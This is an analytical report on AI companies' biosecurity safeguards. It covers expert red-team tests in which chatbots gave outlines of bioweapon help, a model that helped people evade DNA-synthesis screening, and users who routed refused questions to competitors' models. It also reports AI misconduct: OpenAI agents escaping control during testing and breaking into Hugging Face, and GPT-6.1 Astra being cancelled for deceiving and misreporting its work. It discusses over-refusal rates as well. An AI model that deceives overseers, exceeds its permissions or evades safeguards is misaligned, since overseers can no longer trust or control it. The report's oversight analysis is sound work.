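David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats, has described a case in which an AI company learned of a danger before release and did less about it than he wanted. His account appears in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a reprint of an investigation that The New York Times published in April 2026. The company had hired him to test a chatbot. One evening in summer 2025, the chatbot explained how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and outlined a way to release it in public. It also gave him ideas he had not thought to ask about.

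The company added some safeguards after his tests, but Relman considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement bars him from naming the company, so nobody else can compare his account with its system card, ask its executives why they didn't add more safeguards, or check whether the released version still gave such answers.

Relman's account is good evidence that an expert found a serious weakness and that, in his view, the company only partly fixed it. It is much weaker evidence of pressure to release. A launch date may have left no time for a better fix, but the company might also have had other protections that Relman did not see, or its own biologists might have thought the plan less useful to an attacker than he did. A specialist can easily see how to fill the gaps in a dangerous answer, and might overestimate how well others could.

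Other experts also spoke to the newspaper, and several shared more than a dozen conversations in which publicly available chatbots discussed obtaining genetic material, making weapons and spreading them. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, supplied transcripts from ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. A scientist who asked for anonymity got 8,000 words from a Google research tool on making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He found mistakes in the response but thought it could still have helped someone significantly.

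OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied that the conversations were not detailed enough to let anyone cause harm. Google's biologists judged that Esvelt's chats with Gemini contained only public information. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. She said Anthropic accepted some excessive refusals out of caution. In their quoted replies, the companies did not dispute that the conversations took place.

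Much of the disagreement is about whether public information can provide uplift. Finding scattered facts, putting them in order and adapting them to a particular plan takes time and skill, so a model that does this may help even if it reveals no secrets. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, for whom making a virus is often easier than turning it into a weapon. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus but worried about experienced users.

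The specialists' comments suggest that the transcripts are more alarming for the help they offer trained people than for the help they offer novices. High and CB-1 mainly concern people with limited training, so a company could sincerely judge an answer tolerable under its own rules even though Kuhn considers it useful to the people he fears most.

Google nonetheless told the newspaper that its latest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one about the virus. This may be caution, but it is somewhat at odds with the claim that the material posed no danger. Anthropic had changed Claude to refuse questions about one threat to agriculture, but an older version that remained available still discussed it in detail. Sanderford said that Anthropic deliberately relied on older models because they were less likely to provide harmful information. Critics can reasonably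 oppose that choice about risk, but the report does not link it to a deadline or to revenue.

The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. This conflict of interest gives readers some reason to check how the newspaper presents OpenAI, but it has little bearing on Relman's testimony or on transcripts from Google and Anthropic.

The newspaper also reported that in August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of trying to extract a toxin for an Islamic State attack. An investigator said the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. The arrest came before any attack took place, and the case doesn't show whether stricter refusals would have slowed him down.

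### Security warnings at OpenAI

The best evidence that a release date overrode a safety concern comes from outside biology. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They sent the messages, which the newspaper's reporters saw, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the story as carried by The Straits Times, says executives told the employees that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time.

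This is stronger than the GPT-5 report because the newspaper had documents and the executives' reported reason was the schedule itself. Honest disagreement may still have played a part, since the executives may have thought the employees were exaggerating the danger. But the employees were right about the weakness. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

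California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He claims that this created a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair business practices, and he blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to his office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The state is asking the court to stop the conduct and award damages.

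OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that the company had cooperated with Attorney General Bonta. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The admitted incidents are good evidence that OpenAI's controls failed repeatedly, but Bonta still has to prove that they failed because the company put growth first.

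The suit against OpenAI appears to be about cybersecurity alone. Bonta does not mention biology in the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the case, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), and the dangers that KPBS cites from the complaint are cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks and emergency services. The complaint itself may still mention biology in passing. Bonta's office knew of the issue, because in September it had cited attempts to use Anthropic's models for biological weapons when it urged Congress to regulate AI. Even so, the case should count as evidence about OpenAI's management rather than its biological safeguards.

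The state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, the lack of public complaints from the people who test its models for biological danger is less reassuring.

### How strong the cases are

| Case | Best evidence | Did pressure change the decision? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers and rating | Unnamed sources, with some confirmation from OpenAI | Possibly, through the wish to refuse less; the reason for the reported downgrade is unknown | No reported attack |
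| Relman's test | Named expert, unnamed company | Unknown | No reported attack |
| Other experts' transcripts | Transcripts, most from a named expert | No evidence either way | No reported attack |
| Security warnings (not biology) | E-mails that reporters saw | Probably | The Hugging Face break-in followed |
| California's suit (not biology) | OpenAI's admissions and unproven allegations | Alleged | The same break-in and other incidents |

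The strongest evidence of pressure comes from cases outside biology, and evidence of motive is weakest in the biological cases. The e-mails are relevant to biology to the extent that decisions about the two dangers are similar. The same executives make both kinds of decision, under pressure from the same launch dates. But OpenAI had a published threshold and a system of filters for biology long before GPT-5.6, whereas the employees were warning about a gap in its monitoring. It is easier to postpone building a new protection than to remove one that staff already run and outsiders know about. The e-mails make it more plausible that executives would also put a launch ahead of a biological concern, but they don't show that this has happened.

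Commercial motives are also hard to separate from sincere beliefs. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future will be safer if many people have access to powerful AI and can build up society's defences. Someone who believes this will lean towards release even without a financial stake. The belief also serves the financial interests of people who sell access, and the research on auditors suggests that these people might not be able to tell how much those interests had shaped their belief.

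Most of these cases involve OpenAI, which may reflect the sources as much as the company's behavior. ChatGPT has so many users that it will attract more dangerous questions than a smaller rival, even if its safeguards are equally good. OpenAI also attracts more reporters and has more former employees who can talk to them. Fewer stories about xAI or Meta could mean that those companies behave better, or that fewer people there are looking for problems and telling journalists what they find.

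The evidence about models covers more companies than the evidence about executives. Antena 3 reported that users asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions, though it is unclear whether they wanted weapons or were testing the limits. Esvelt's transcripts came from three companies' products. A separate report cited by the Times found that Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological requests. Dangerous answers are therefore a problem across the industry, but they can result from imperfect filters as well as from pressure.

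Claims about what one company's executives said, or why they changed a rating, don't transfer to other companies in the same way. Anthropic and Google also want to release models quickly and please customers, which is a reason to expect similar arguments there. But each company has different leaders and rules, and an OpenAI e-mail can't show what Anthropic's executives told their staff. Relman's case might be the exception, since the company that hired him could be any of them.

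## What internal teams can do that outsiders cannot

OpenAI's own employees reportedly found the dangerous answers ChatGPT had given about weapons and poisons. Nobody outside the company could have searched its users' conversations, suspended their accounts or changed the filters. A system that relied only on outside reviewers would therefore probably catch less misuse, even if release pressure biases internal safety teams.

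### The advantages of working inside

Employees can test a model repeatedly during training. If its biological ability rises faster than they expected, they may have months to prepare safeguards, whereas an outside tester who first sees a nearly finished model may have only days before launch. Employees can also test the model with and without its safeguards.

User records are valuable because a single request often reveals little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and that some of the people doing the work may not know its purpose. It cites Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. A filter that examines one question would have little chance of detecting such a programme, but an investigator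 who can read an account's history and connect it with related accounts would have a better one.

Employees can also fix what they find. To make Fable 5's biology classifier more accurate, Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules that separate permitted from forbidden requests, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this took several weeks. A company can suspend an account within hours and without anyone's permission, but an outsider who discovers misuse has to report it and hope that the company acts.

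Developers could share some of these advantages:

| Advantage | Could an outsider have it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing during training | Yes, by working inside the company | The developer must let them in early |
| A version without safeguards | Yes, and some testers have had one | More people with access means more risk of a leak |
| User conversations and account histories | In part, through samples or summaries | Users' privacy |
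| Changing the model or its filters | No, though a government could order a change | Only the developer controls the model |
| Acting within hours | Only by alerting the developer | The developer has to respond |

Privacy is the hardest of these limits to remove. People who use Claude or ChatGPT have not agreed to let strangers read their conversations, although a developer could show reviewers a sample with the names taken out.

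Some customers don't want the developer to keep records. By default, organisations that use Mythos must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists data retention, price and safeguards among the subjects of customer feedback that the company tried to address. Anthropic is now preparing a system to run automated monitoring on records that customers store themselves. This might preserve most of the protection, but it also means commercial pressure can affect how much a safety team sees, as well as how the team interprets it.

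### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of practising scientists using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The users had bypassed the company's restrictions on which countries can use its models, and some had disguised their work. Anthropic does "not assert that they intended harm".

Two cases involved research that could make a virus more dangerous. In one, in May 2026, a classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application about a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic's staff still investigated because they were worried that the application named civilian researchers but planned the work at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

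In the other case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so all the exchanges were with two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that the models gave mainly clerical help with planning and analysing the research.

The remaining cases were harder to classify. One person used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It was about poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to understand how to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not block the work. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins. They described largely medical goals, but one told Claude to describe the toxins only vaguely in progress reports.

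Two 2026 headlines, Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, are more reassuring than Anthropic's own text. In four of the five cases, Claude had helped the users before Anthropic closed their accounts. In the first case, the platform's operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit research from the same project, while the platform sent other companies' more permissive models the questions that Claude would refuse.

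These cases are therefore better evidence that internal monitoring can discover misuse than that it can stop it. An outside tester could have learned from experiments that the classifiers let some toxin research through, but could not have learned that people connected with state programmes were using Claude for it. Anthropic says it shared its findings from the first case with the authorities and the other AI companies affected. It argues that developers now see threats that even governments cannot.

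Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. Investigators therefore have to read a lot of harmless work to find the few projects that matter, and they may still not be able to tell what a project is for. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on which countries are allowed access, so a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country might have kept access.

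Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through trusted access. Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense now at the Council on Strategic Risks, told The New York Times that only trusted researchers should have tools this capable. But such a scheme works only if its identity checks do, and the people in these cases had already made some effort to hide who they were.

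### Decisions that cost the companies something

Internal teams' access would be of little use if their companies never acted on bad news. Several decisions suggest that they sometimes do.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without proof that the model needed them, while its rivals were still saying that their own models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Anthropic could have called its test results inconclusive and released the model with ordinary protections, but it chose to pay for classifiers and risk annoying its customers. OpenAI made a similar choice in July, when it rated ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence.

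In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, written in about August 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman notes that xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not announce until August that the model had dangerous abilities and required safeguards.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for people doing beneficial research. It therefore planned a less restricted service for institutions that already had agreements with the company, which it would select after considering their biosafety and security. Independent scientists and small laboratories would probably find it harder to qualify.

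Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 but blocked almost all biology requests, sending them to a less capable model instead. Anthropic said that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find anywhere else, and that it had known the block would frustrate legitimate users. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers soon after the launch.

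The timing was awkward because Anthropic was trying to sell to biologists. On 30 June it released an application for researchers, announced in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). In *Claude accelerates protein design*, it presented its models' results on early drug-development tasks while acknowledging that it blocked life science research in its most capable model. Even after it loosened the filters in August, Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology or drug development. It has since begun to admit approved professionals through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

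The most expensive of these decisions may have been OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026. The model was meant to power ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company's developer conference was days or weeks away. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and its permissions. OpenAI decided to work on making its next models safer instead.

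OpenAI stopped the release because of deception and unauthorised actions, not biological risk. The decision shows that internal tests can stop a flagship release shortly before launch. It doesn't show that a worrying biological result would have the same effect, especially since OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face break-in.

### The cost of refusing too much

A safety team could prevent nearly all biological misuse by blocking every question about biology, but that would also block patients asking about their test results and students asking for help with homework. Medical research would suffer too, because it often resembles dangerous work. Anthropic points out that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

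When dangerous questions are rare, most of the questions a filter blocks can be harmless, even if the filter is quite accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of every 10,000 biology questions are dangerous, and that a filter catches nine of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 100 harmless questions, or about 11 for every dangerous one it catches.

Anthropic's figures suggest that its first Fable filter was far too strict. The August update removed about 85% of the biology blocks, so by Anthropic's later standard, most of the biology questions the filter had blocked were safe for its best model to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem in SecureBio's test. It answered nearly all the harmless prompts but failed to refuse about a third of the high-risk ones.

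Refusing too much can also make misuse harder to detect. The developer of the platform that Anthropic discovered saw Claude's refusals as a problem for its customers, so it used a competitor's model to get around them. Some of those customers were doing ordinary research. Once customers leave, Anthropic can no longer see what they are working on, and the next company may not be monitoring them. A strict filter on one model can also send people to a weaker model with fewer safeguards, as it did in the bird flu case. The researcher got less help from the weaker model, but Anthropic was left relying on that model's lack of ability.

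Wanting fewer refusals can therefore come from concern about safety. It is more suspicious if the company accepts a larger number of dangerous answers in return, loosens a filter before testing the new one, or adjusts its standards to meet a launch date. The most useful evidence would be the share of dangerous requests that get through. Anthropic announced how far its blocks had fallen and said it had checked that the new classifier still caught harmful content, but it did not publish that share.

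Anthropic says it wants to get Fable 5 to "as many of our users as possible, as quickly as possible". This commercial aim gives outsiders a reason to want the missing figure, but it isn't evidence that the figure is bad.

### Whether the caution is real

Some critics regard public warnings about AI as advertising. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic makes claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeats them without asking questions. This complaint has some basis in the case of the misuse report, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its account. Ortutay notes that the company published the report while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after a researcher announced he was resigning because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly.

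The report also supports policies that would suit Anthropic. If governments accepted that only trusted access was safe, companies with established verification schemes would have an advantage.

Anthropic's report includes several details that a report written purely as advertising would probably have left out. Anthropic disclosed that a banned operator had returned within days, that its classifiers had let three of the five projects through, and that Claude had written much of the code for sending refused questions elsewhere. It also revealed that Opus 5 had drafted the poxvirus application, after telling customers that sending Fable's biology requests to Opus 5 was safer because Opus 5 could give a malicious user less help. These admissions make the report more credible, but they cannot establish that Anthropic included everything important.

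Caution may also be cheap if it affects few customers. For example, if a new model earned $50 million a week, 4% of it from biologists, blocking biology questions for eight weeks would cost $16 million, while holding back the whole model for that long would cost $400 million. A firm that had to choose between the two would block biology questions even if it cared only about money.

Anthropic faced a choice like this, and it acknowledges that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. It used the broad block partly to release the model sooner. But a careless firm could instead have released the model with a narrow filter and lost neither amount. The firm in the example gives up $16 million by choosing the broad filter over the narrow one, and it does so mainly to protect people who aren't its customers.

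Stein-Perlman raises a harder problem in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. A company can argue that its model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities or because its safeguards prevent misuse. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all using the second argument for their most powerful models. The public then depends on two further claims, that the filters work and that nobody can steal the model's weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards. Stein-Perlman examines how well each company supported these claims.

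He thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence for their filters, though not a complete argument that the models were safe. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about how well its safeguards worked. xAI said it had installed filters without describing them, and he found that Grok 4 still answered direct questions about making a chemical weapon. He acknowledged that xAI might have designed its safeguards to be narrow.

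The claims about theft were weaker. OpenAI said little of substance about its security, and he considered xAI's claim very implausible. Anthropic claimed to be protected against organised criminals, but its security standard excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. He argued that this exception probably covered many people, and that outsiders could hack some of them. Anthropic added the exception just before the standard became compulsory, and he presumed it did so because it could not meet the old standard. This makes the company's decision to accept a stricter category of safeguards for Claude Opus 4 look less generous, since it also made part of that category easier to satisfy.

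Companies have a fair reason to keep security details private, because the details would help thieves. But readers cannot tell whether the secrecy is necessary or hides a weak defence. Safety teams are useful because they have inside access, but their claims are hard to check for the same reason, and this problem grows as companies rely more on safeguards.

Stein-Perlman is nonetheless fairly optimistic that companies can prevent misuse through their own services. He thinks developers largely know how, and that in the worst case they could stop offering the model widely. He worries more about stolen weights and about models that act against their developers' wishes. His assessment is more than a year old. The cases that Anthropic published in 2026 suggest that its classifiers work well on the subjects they cover, but that much worrying research falls outside them.

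### What a purely commercial firm would have done

A firm that cared only about profit would still take some precautions to avoid lawsuits, scandals and government restrictions. Anthropic has faced government restrictions itself, as the announcements in its *Claude Mythos 5.2* indicate that US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time after its launch. A decision is good evidence of concern for the public only if a purely profit-driven firm would probably have decided differently.

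Trusted access fails this test because a profit-seeking firm with strict filters would want it anyway. It lets the firm sell its best model to drug companies and universities that the filters would otherwise block.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. It must have been expensive, but a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. Customers who use it to write software would suffer directly from those faults and might leave. They would not suffer in the same way if a model gave somebody else dangerous biological advice. A commercial firm could therefore cancel a deceptive model and still release one with weak biological safeguards.

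The precautionary ratings of 2025 are somewhat better evidence. Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards without waiting for a rival to do so, although a purely commercial firm could have used the uncertain test results to justify waiting. But Anthropic's reputation for safety may have been worth more than the classifiers cost, and when OpenAI followed two months later, it knew that its main competitor had accepted a similar burden.

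The Fable launch is the hardest decision to explain by profit alone. Anthropic blocked most biology in its best model while it was seeking scientists as customers, and its later tests suggest that a much narrower filter would have satisfied most users. Fear of a scandal before selling shares might explain some of this caution, but a narrower filter aimed at the most obvious weapons questions would have given considerable protection with less lost revenue. How much revenue Anthropic gave up depends on how much biologists would have spent on Fable in those months and how many of them used another Claude model instead.

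## How independent the outside reviewers are and what they find

An outside reviewer can test a filter without knowing why the company chose it. If a biologist with no stake in Anthropic's sales had measured how many dangerous requests got past Fable's loosened filter, readers would have less need to guess at the company's motives. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, warned that results can be biased when "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She argued that outsiders can offer more depth, breadth and independence. Whether they do depends largely on their arrangements with the developer.

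### The parts of independence

A reviewer's independence depends on who pays for the work, who grants access to the model, who chooses the tests, who decides what gets published, and who can halt the release. A reviewer can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. Suppose a university pays a virologist's salary, but the developer picks which version of the model she tests, and she needs the developer's approval to publish. She has no financial reason to please the developer, but the public might never learn what she found.

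SecureBio, which reviews biological risk for both OpenAI and Anthropic, has several sources of income, so it can more easily afford to lose a client. According to its published principles, it asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments unpaid. The principles also commit it to disclosing in its public reports whether it was paid, and to never taking funding that depends on the results. It has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has paid it to develop biological tests, and it is now doing three years of similar work for the European Commission.

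OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, either in money or in free use of its models, and that some decline. This makes it more likely that OpenAI paid Sequitur and the two pandemic experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra, though they may have declined. OpenAI also says that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a company that dislikes one report can still hire someone else for the next. The valuation experiment described earlier also suggests that a fixed fee may not remove bias.

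Experts whom a developer hires individually are less independent than SecureBio. OpenAI gave a panel of specialists versions of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 that answer any request, even a harmful one. The specialists invented their own biological scenarios and rated how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. But they gave their ratings through OpenAI's surveys, and OpenAI reported the results in its system cards. Outside assessors also sign confidentiality agreements, which can stop an expert such as Relman from even naming the company whose model worried him.

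Governments fund CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, so their testers don't depend on a developer for their salaries. But a government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, which gives it a different reason to avoid bad news. Both institutes have tested unreleased models by agreement with the developers. OpenAI stated in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had worked with both, and that outside assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. That is good access, although some testers reportedly had less than a week to use o3.

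Academics who have no contract with the developer choose their own methods and publish what they like. But they can usually test only the released product, like everyone else, so when a model refuses a question they can't tell whether it knows the answer. Their questions can also look like an attacker's. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", rules that would protect people who test models in good faith.

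| Reviewer | Who pays | Access before release | Who chooses the method | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Charities, governments and some developers | By the developer's invitation | SecureBio | SecureBio writes the report, but the developer may have to approve it |
| Experts hired by a developer | The developer, unless they decline | By the developer's invitation | The experts and the developer | Mostly the developer |
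| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Taxpayers | By agreement with the developer | Mainly the institute | Depends on agreements that are rarely public |
| Academics with no contract | Universities and grants | Usually none | The academics | The academics |

None of these reviewers can halt a release. The governments behind the two institutes have more influence than the testers. For example, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the US government's request. Unless a government steps in, a reviewer who finds a serious danger has to persuade the developer to act, or hope that it will act to avoid bad publicity.

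### Who controls publication

SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, and helped to write its AEF-1 standard for independent assessments. To meet the standard, SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model close to the one they will release, as well as versions without safeguards. If its access was too limited to judge something important, it says so in its public report. SecureBio chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes the report. The developer sees the text before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio leaves something out, it tells readers whether the omission affects its conclusions.

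The developers' terms appear to give them more control than this. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and makes anything they discover using a version of a model that is not yet public confidential. Testers learn the most from early versions and versions without safeguards, many of which are never released. Read literally, the contract would therefore let OpenAI keep the testers' most important findings private even after the launch. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

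OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and several testers have published critical work under such terms. SecureBio also needs Anthropic's approval before publishing its findings, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio's principles describe what it intends to insist on, but they can't override a contract. If a developer blocked publication of an unwelcome result, SecureBio could refuse to work with that developer again, but it would then lose access to the developer's next model.

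The organisations that AEF-1 governs helped to write it, a weakness it shares with the developers' safety frameworks. SecureBio also rates its own compliance. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government backing that could withdraw a reviewer's accreditation.

### The review of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra is the best recent example of an outside reviewer finding a biological weakness before release. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026. SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October, received revised versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later, and SecureBio published a summary on 2 December.

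OpenAI gave SecureBio versions of the model with different protections. One had no biological safeguards. Another had its system-level classifiers switched off but kept the refusals trained into the model, and others had the full protections meant for customers. SecureBio could compare them to tell which layer was stopping a request. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods, which included automated tests and questioning by its own virologists.

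The most important finding came from a test of whether the model would help someone evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to avoid supplying dangerous material. With the classifiers off, the early version refused 2.1% of requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. The version with no safeguards scored about 70% on the test, so the model had considerable ability in this area.

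After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. In the versions with full protections, the classifiers had blocked every request throughout, so they would probably have stopped an ordinary customer who made such a request even if nobody had found the weakness. The weakness would have mattered more if an attacker had found a way past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted-access user who turned out to be dishonest.

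The figure of 2.1% may also make the early version look worse than it was. SecureBio found that the model sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless before helping. This reduced the immediate danger, but SecureBio thought a user might still be able to apply the advice to something harmful.

The review is good evidence that outsiders can improve a model before its release. SecureBio found a weakness within four days, and OpenAI changed the model within the next week. OpenAI may already have known about the weakness or been about to find it, because its own tests had shown that the model resisted jailbreaks less well than before. SecureBio's report may still have given OpenAI a reason to fix it sooner.

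A perfect score on the second attempt doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the underlying problem. A developer could train a model to refuse one kind of question but still answer similar ones. SecureBio tries to prevent this by keeping some of its questions entirely private, withholding the marking scheme for others and giving developers only summary scores. It also forbids them to train on its tests. These precautions make cheating harder, but even an honest developer's fix can be too narrow.

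OpenAI also had little reason to resist this finding. Few paying customers want help evading DNA screening, and the repair doesn't seem to have delayed the launch. A finding that required a three-month delay to its flagship model would have been a much harder test of whether the company listens to outsiders. SecureBio could not have required such a delay, and if it had raised a serious new problem in its final report, OpenAI would have had only four days to deal with it before the planned launch.

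Eighteen days from first access to final report is also too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, and SecureBio had only a week with the revised versions. This was still an improvement on its review of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when it had only one week of access in total. The biological filters were off for that whole week, so SecureBio could not have measured how well they worked.

SecureBio's public report came out on 2 December, 15 days after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers who started using the model in November had OpenAI's account of its safety but not SecureBio's. If SecureBio had disagreed with OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were good enough, its public report would have come out too late to influence the decision to launch.

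### Refusals that change after launch

A review before release can also go out of date, because developers keep adjusting their filters. SecureBio has begun to measure these changes by regularly asking models from ten developers the same questions. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, published on 12 November 2026, describes the first results.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals with BioTIER, a benchmark of 542 prompts that specialists wrote and sorted by risk. The most dangerous prompts cover topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. Others concern risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and the rest are about harmless biology or subjects close to the boundary. A model for general users should refuse the first two groups and answer the harmless one. SecureBio scores correct refusals and correct answers separately, so a model that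 refuses everything would do badly on the second score.

Between 29 October and 5 November, the share of harmless questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while its score for refusing dangerous ones stayed near 99%. Anthropic had said it was reducing false alarms without weakening its protection, and this is independent evidence that it did so for at least one model. Such evidence was missing when Anthropic loosened the filters on Fable 5, although Opus 5.5 is a different model.

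In early October, xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the prompts it should have refused, but by early November it refused only about 80%. The change did little for legitimate users, because the model was already answering nearly all the harmless questions. The roughly 20% that got through in November is about four times the limit xAI set for its own tests in 2025, though the company may not intend to restrict all the subjects that SecureBio includes.

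Safeguards can also become stricter after a release. When SecureBio retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the product's refusal score had risen from 46% to 74%. Most of the new refusals came from a filter outside the model, which suggests that Google had added or tightened one.

Some variation is random, since a model can answer the same question differently on different days. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, though, because SecureBio traced them to how often an external filter blocked a prompt. A fixed set of questions reveals less about attackers who keep rewording a request until one version gets through. But SecureBio can run these tests on products already on sale, so it doesn't need a developer to give it access to an unreleased model, and it can discover changes that a developer never announced.

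Brundage and colleagues argue that every assessment should state the conditions under which it remains valid and should lapse when those conditions change. Under that rule, a refusal score from October would no longer count as evidence about Grok 4.7 in November.

### Reviewers who work inside the company

Most outside testers send questions to a model over the internet. They can measure its answers, but they can't see whether staff investigate an alarm, who is allowed to switch off a filter, or why an executive changed a risk rating. Embedded assessment is meant to let outsiders check these things by working inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents.

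*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares embedded assessment with inspections of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. It came out in September, soon after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit such assessors. The paper recommends that assessors have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a company give its reasons whenever it withholds something. It also recommends that assessors work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but not a finding that was merely embarrassing, and the assessors could tell readers if a deletion mattered.

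The paper also recommends that companies make a named senior employee responsible for responding to the assessors' findings, refer serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and publish which recommendations they accept. As the system matured, the assessors would take the worst unresolved problems to a government. The assessors would still have no veto, but executives could no longer ignore a warning without anyone above them knowing.

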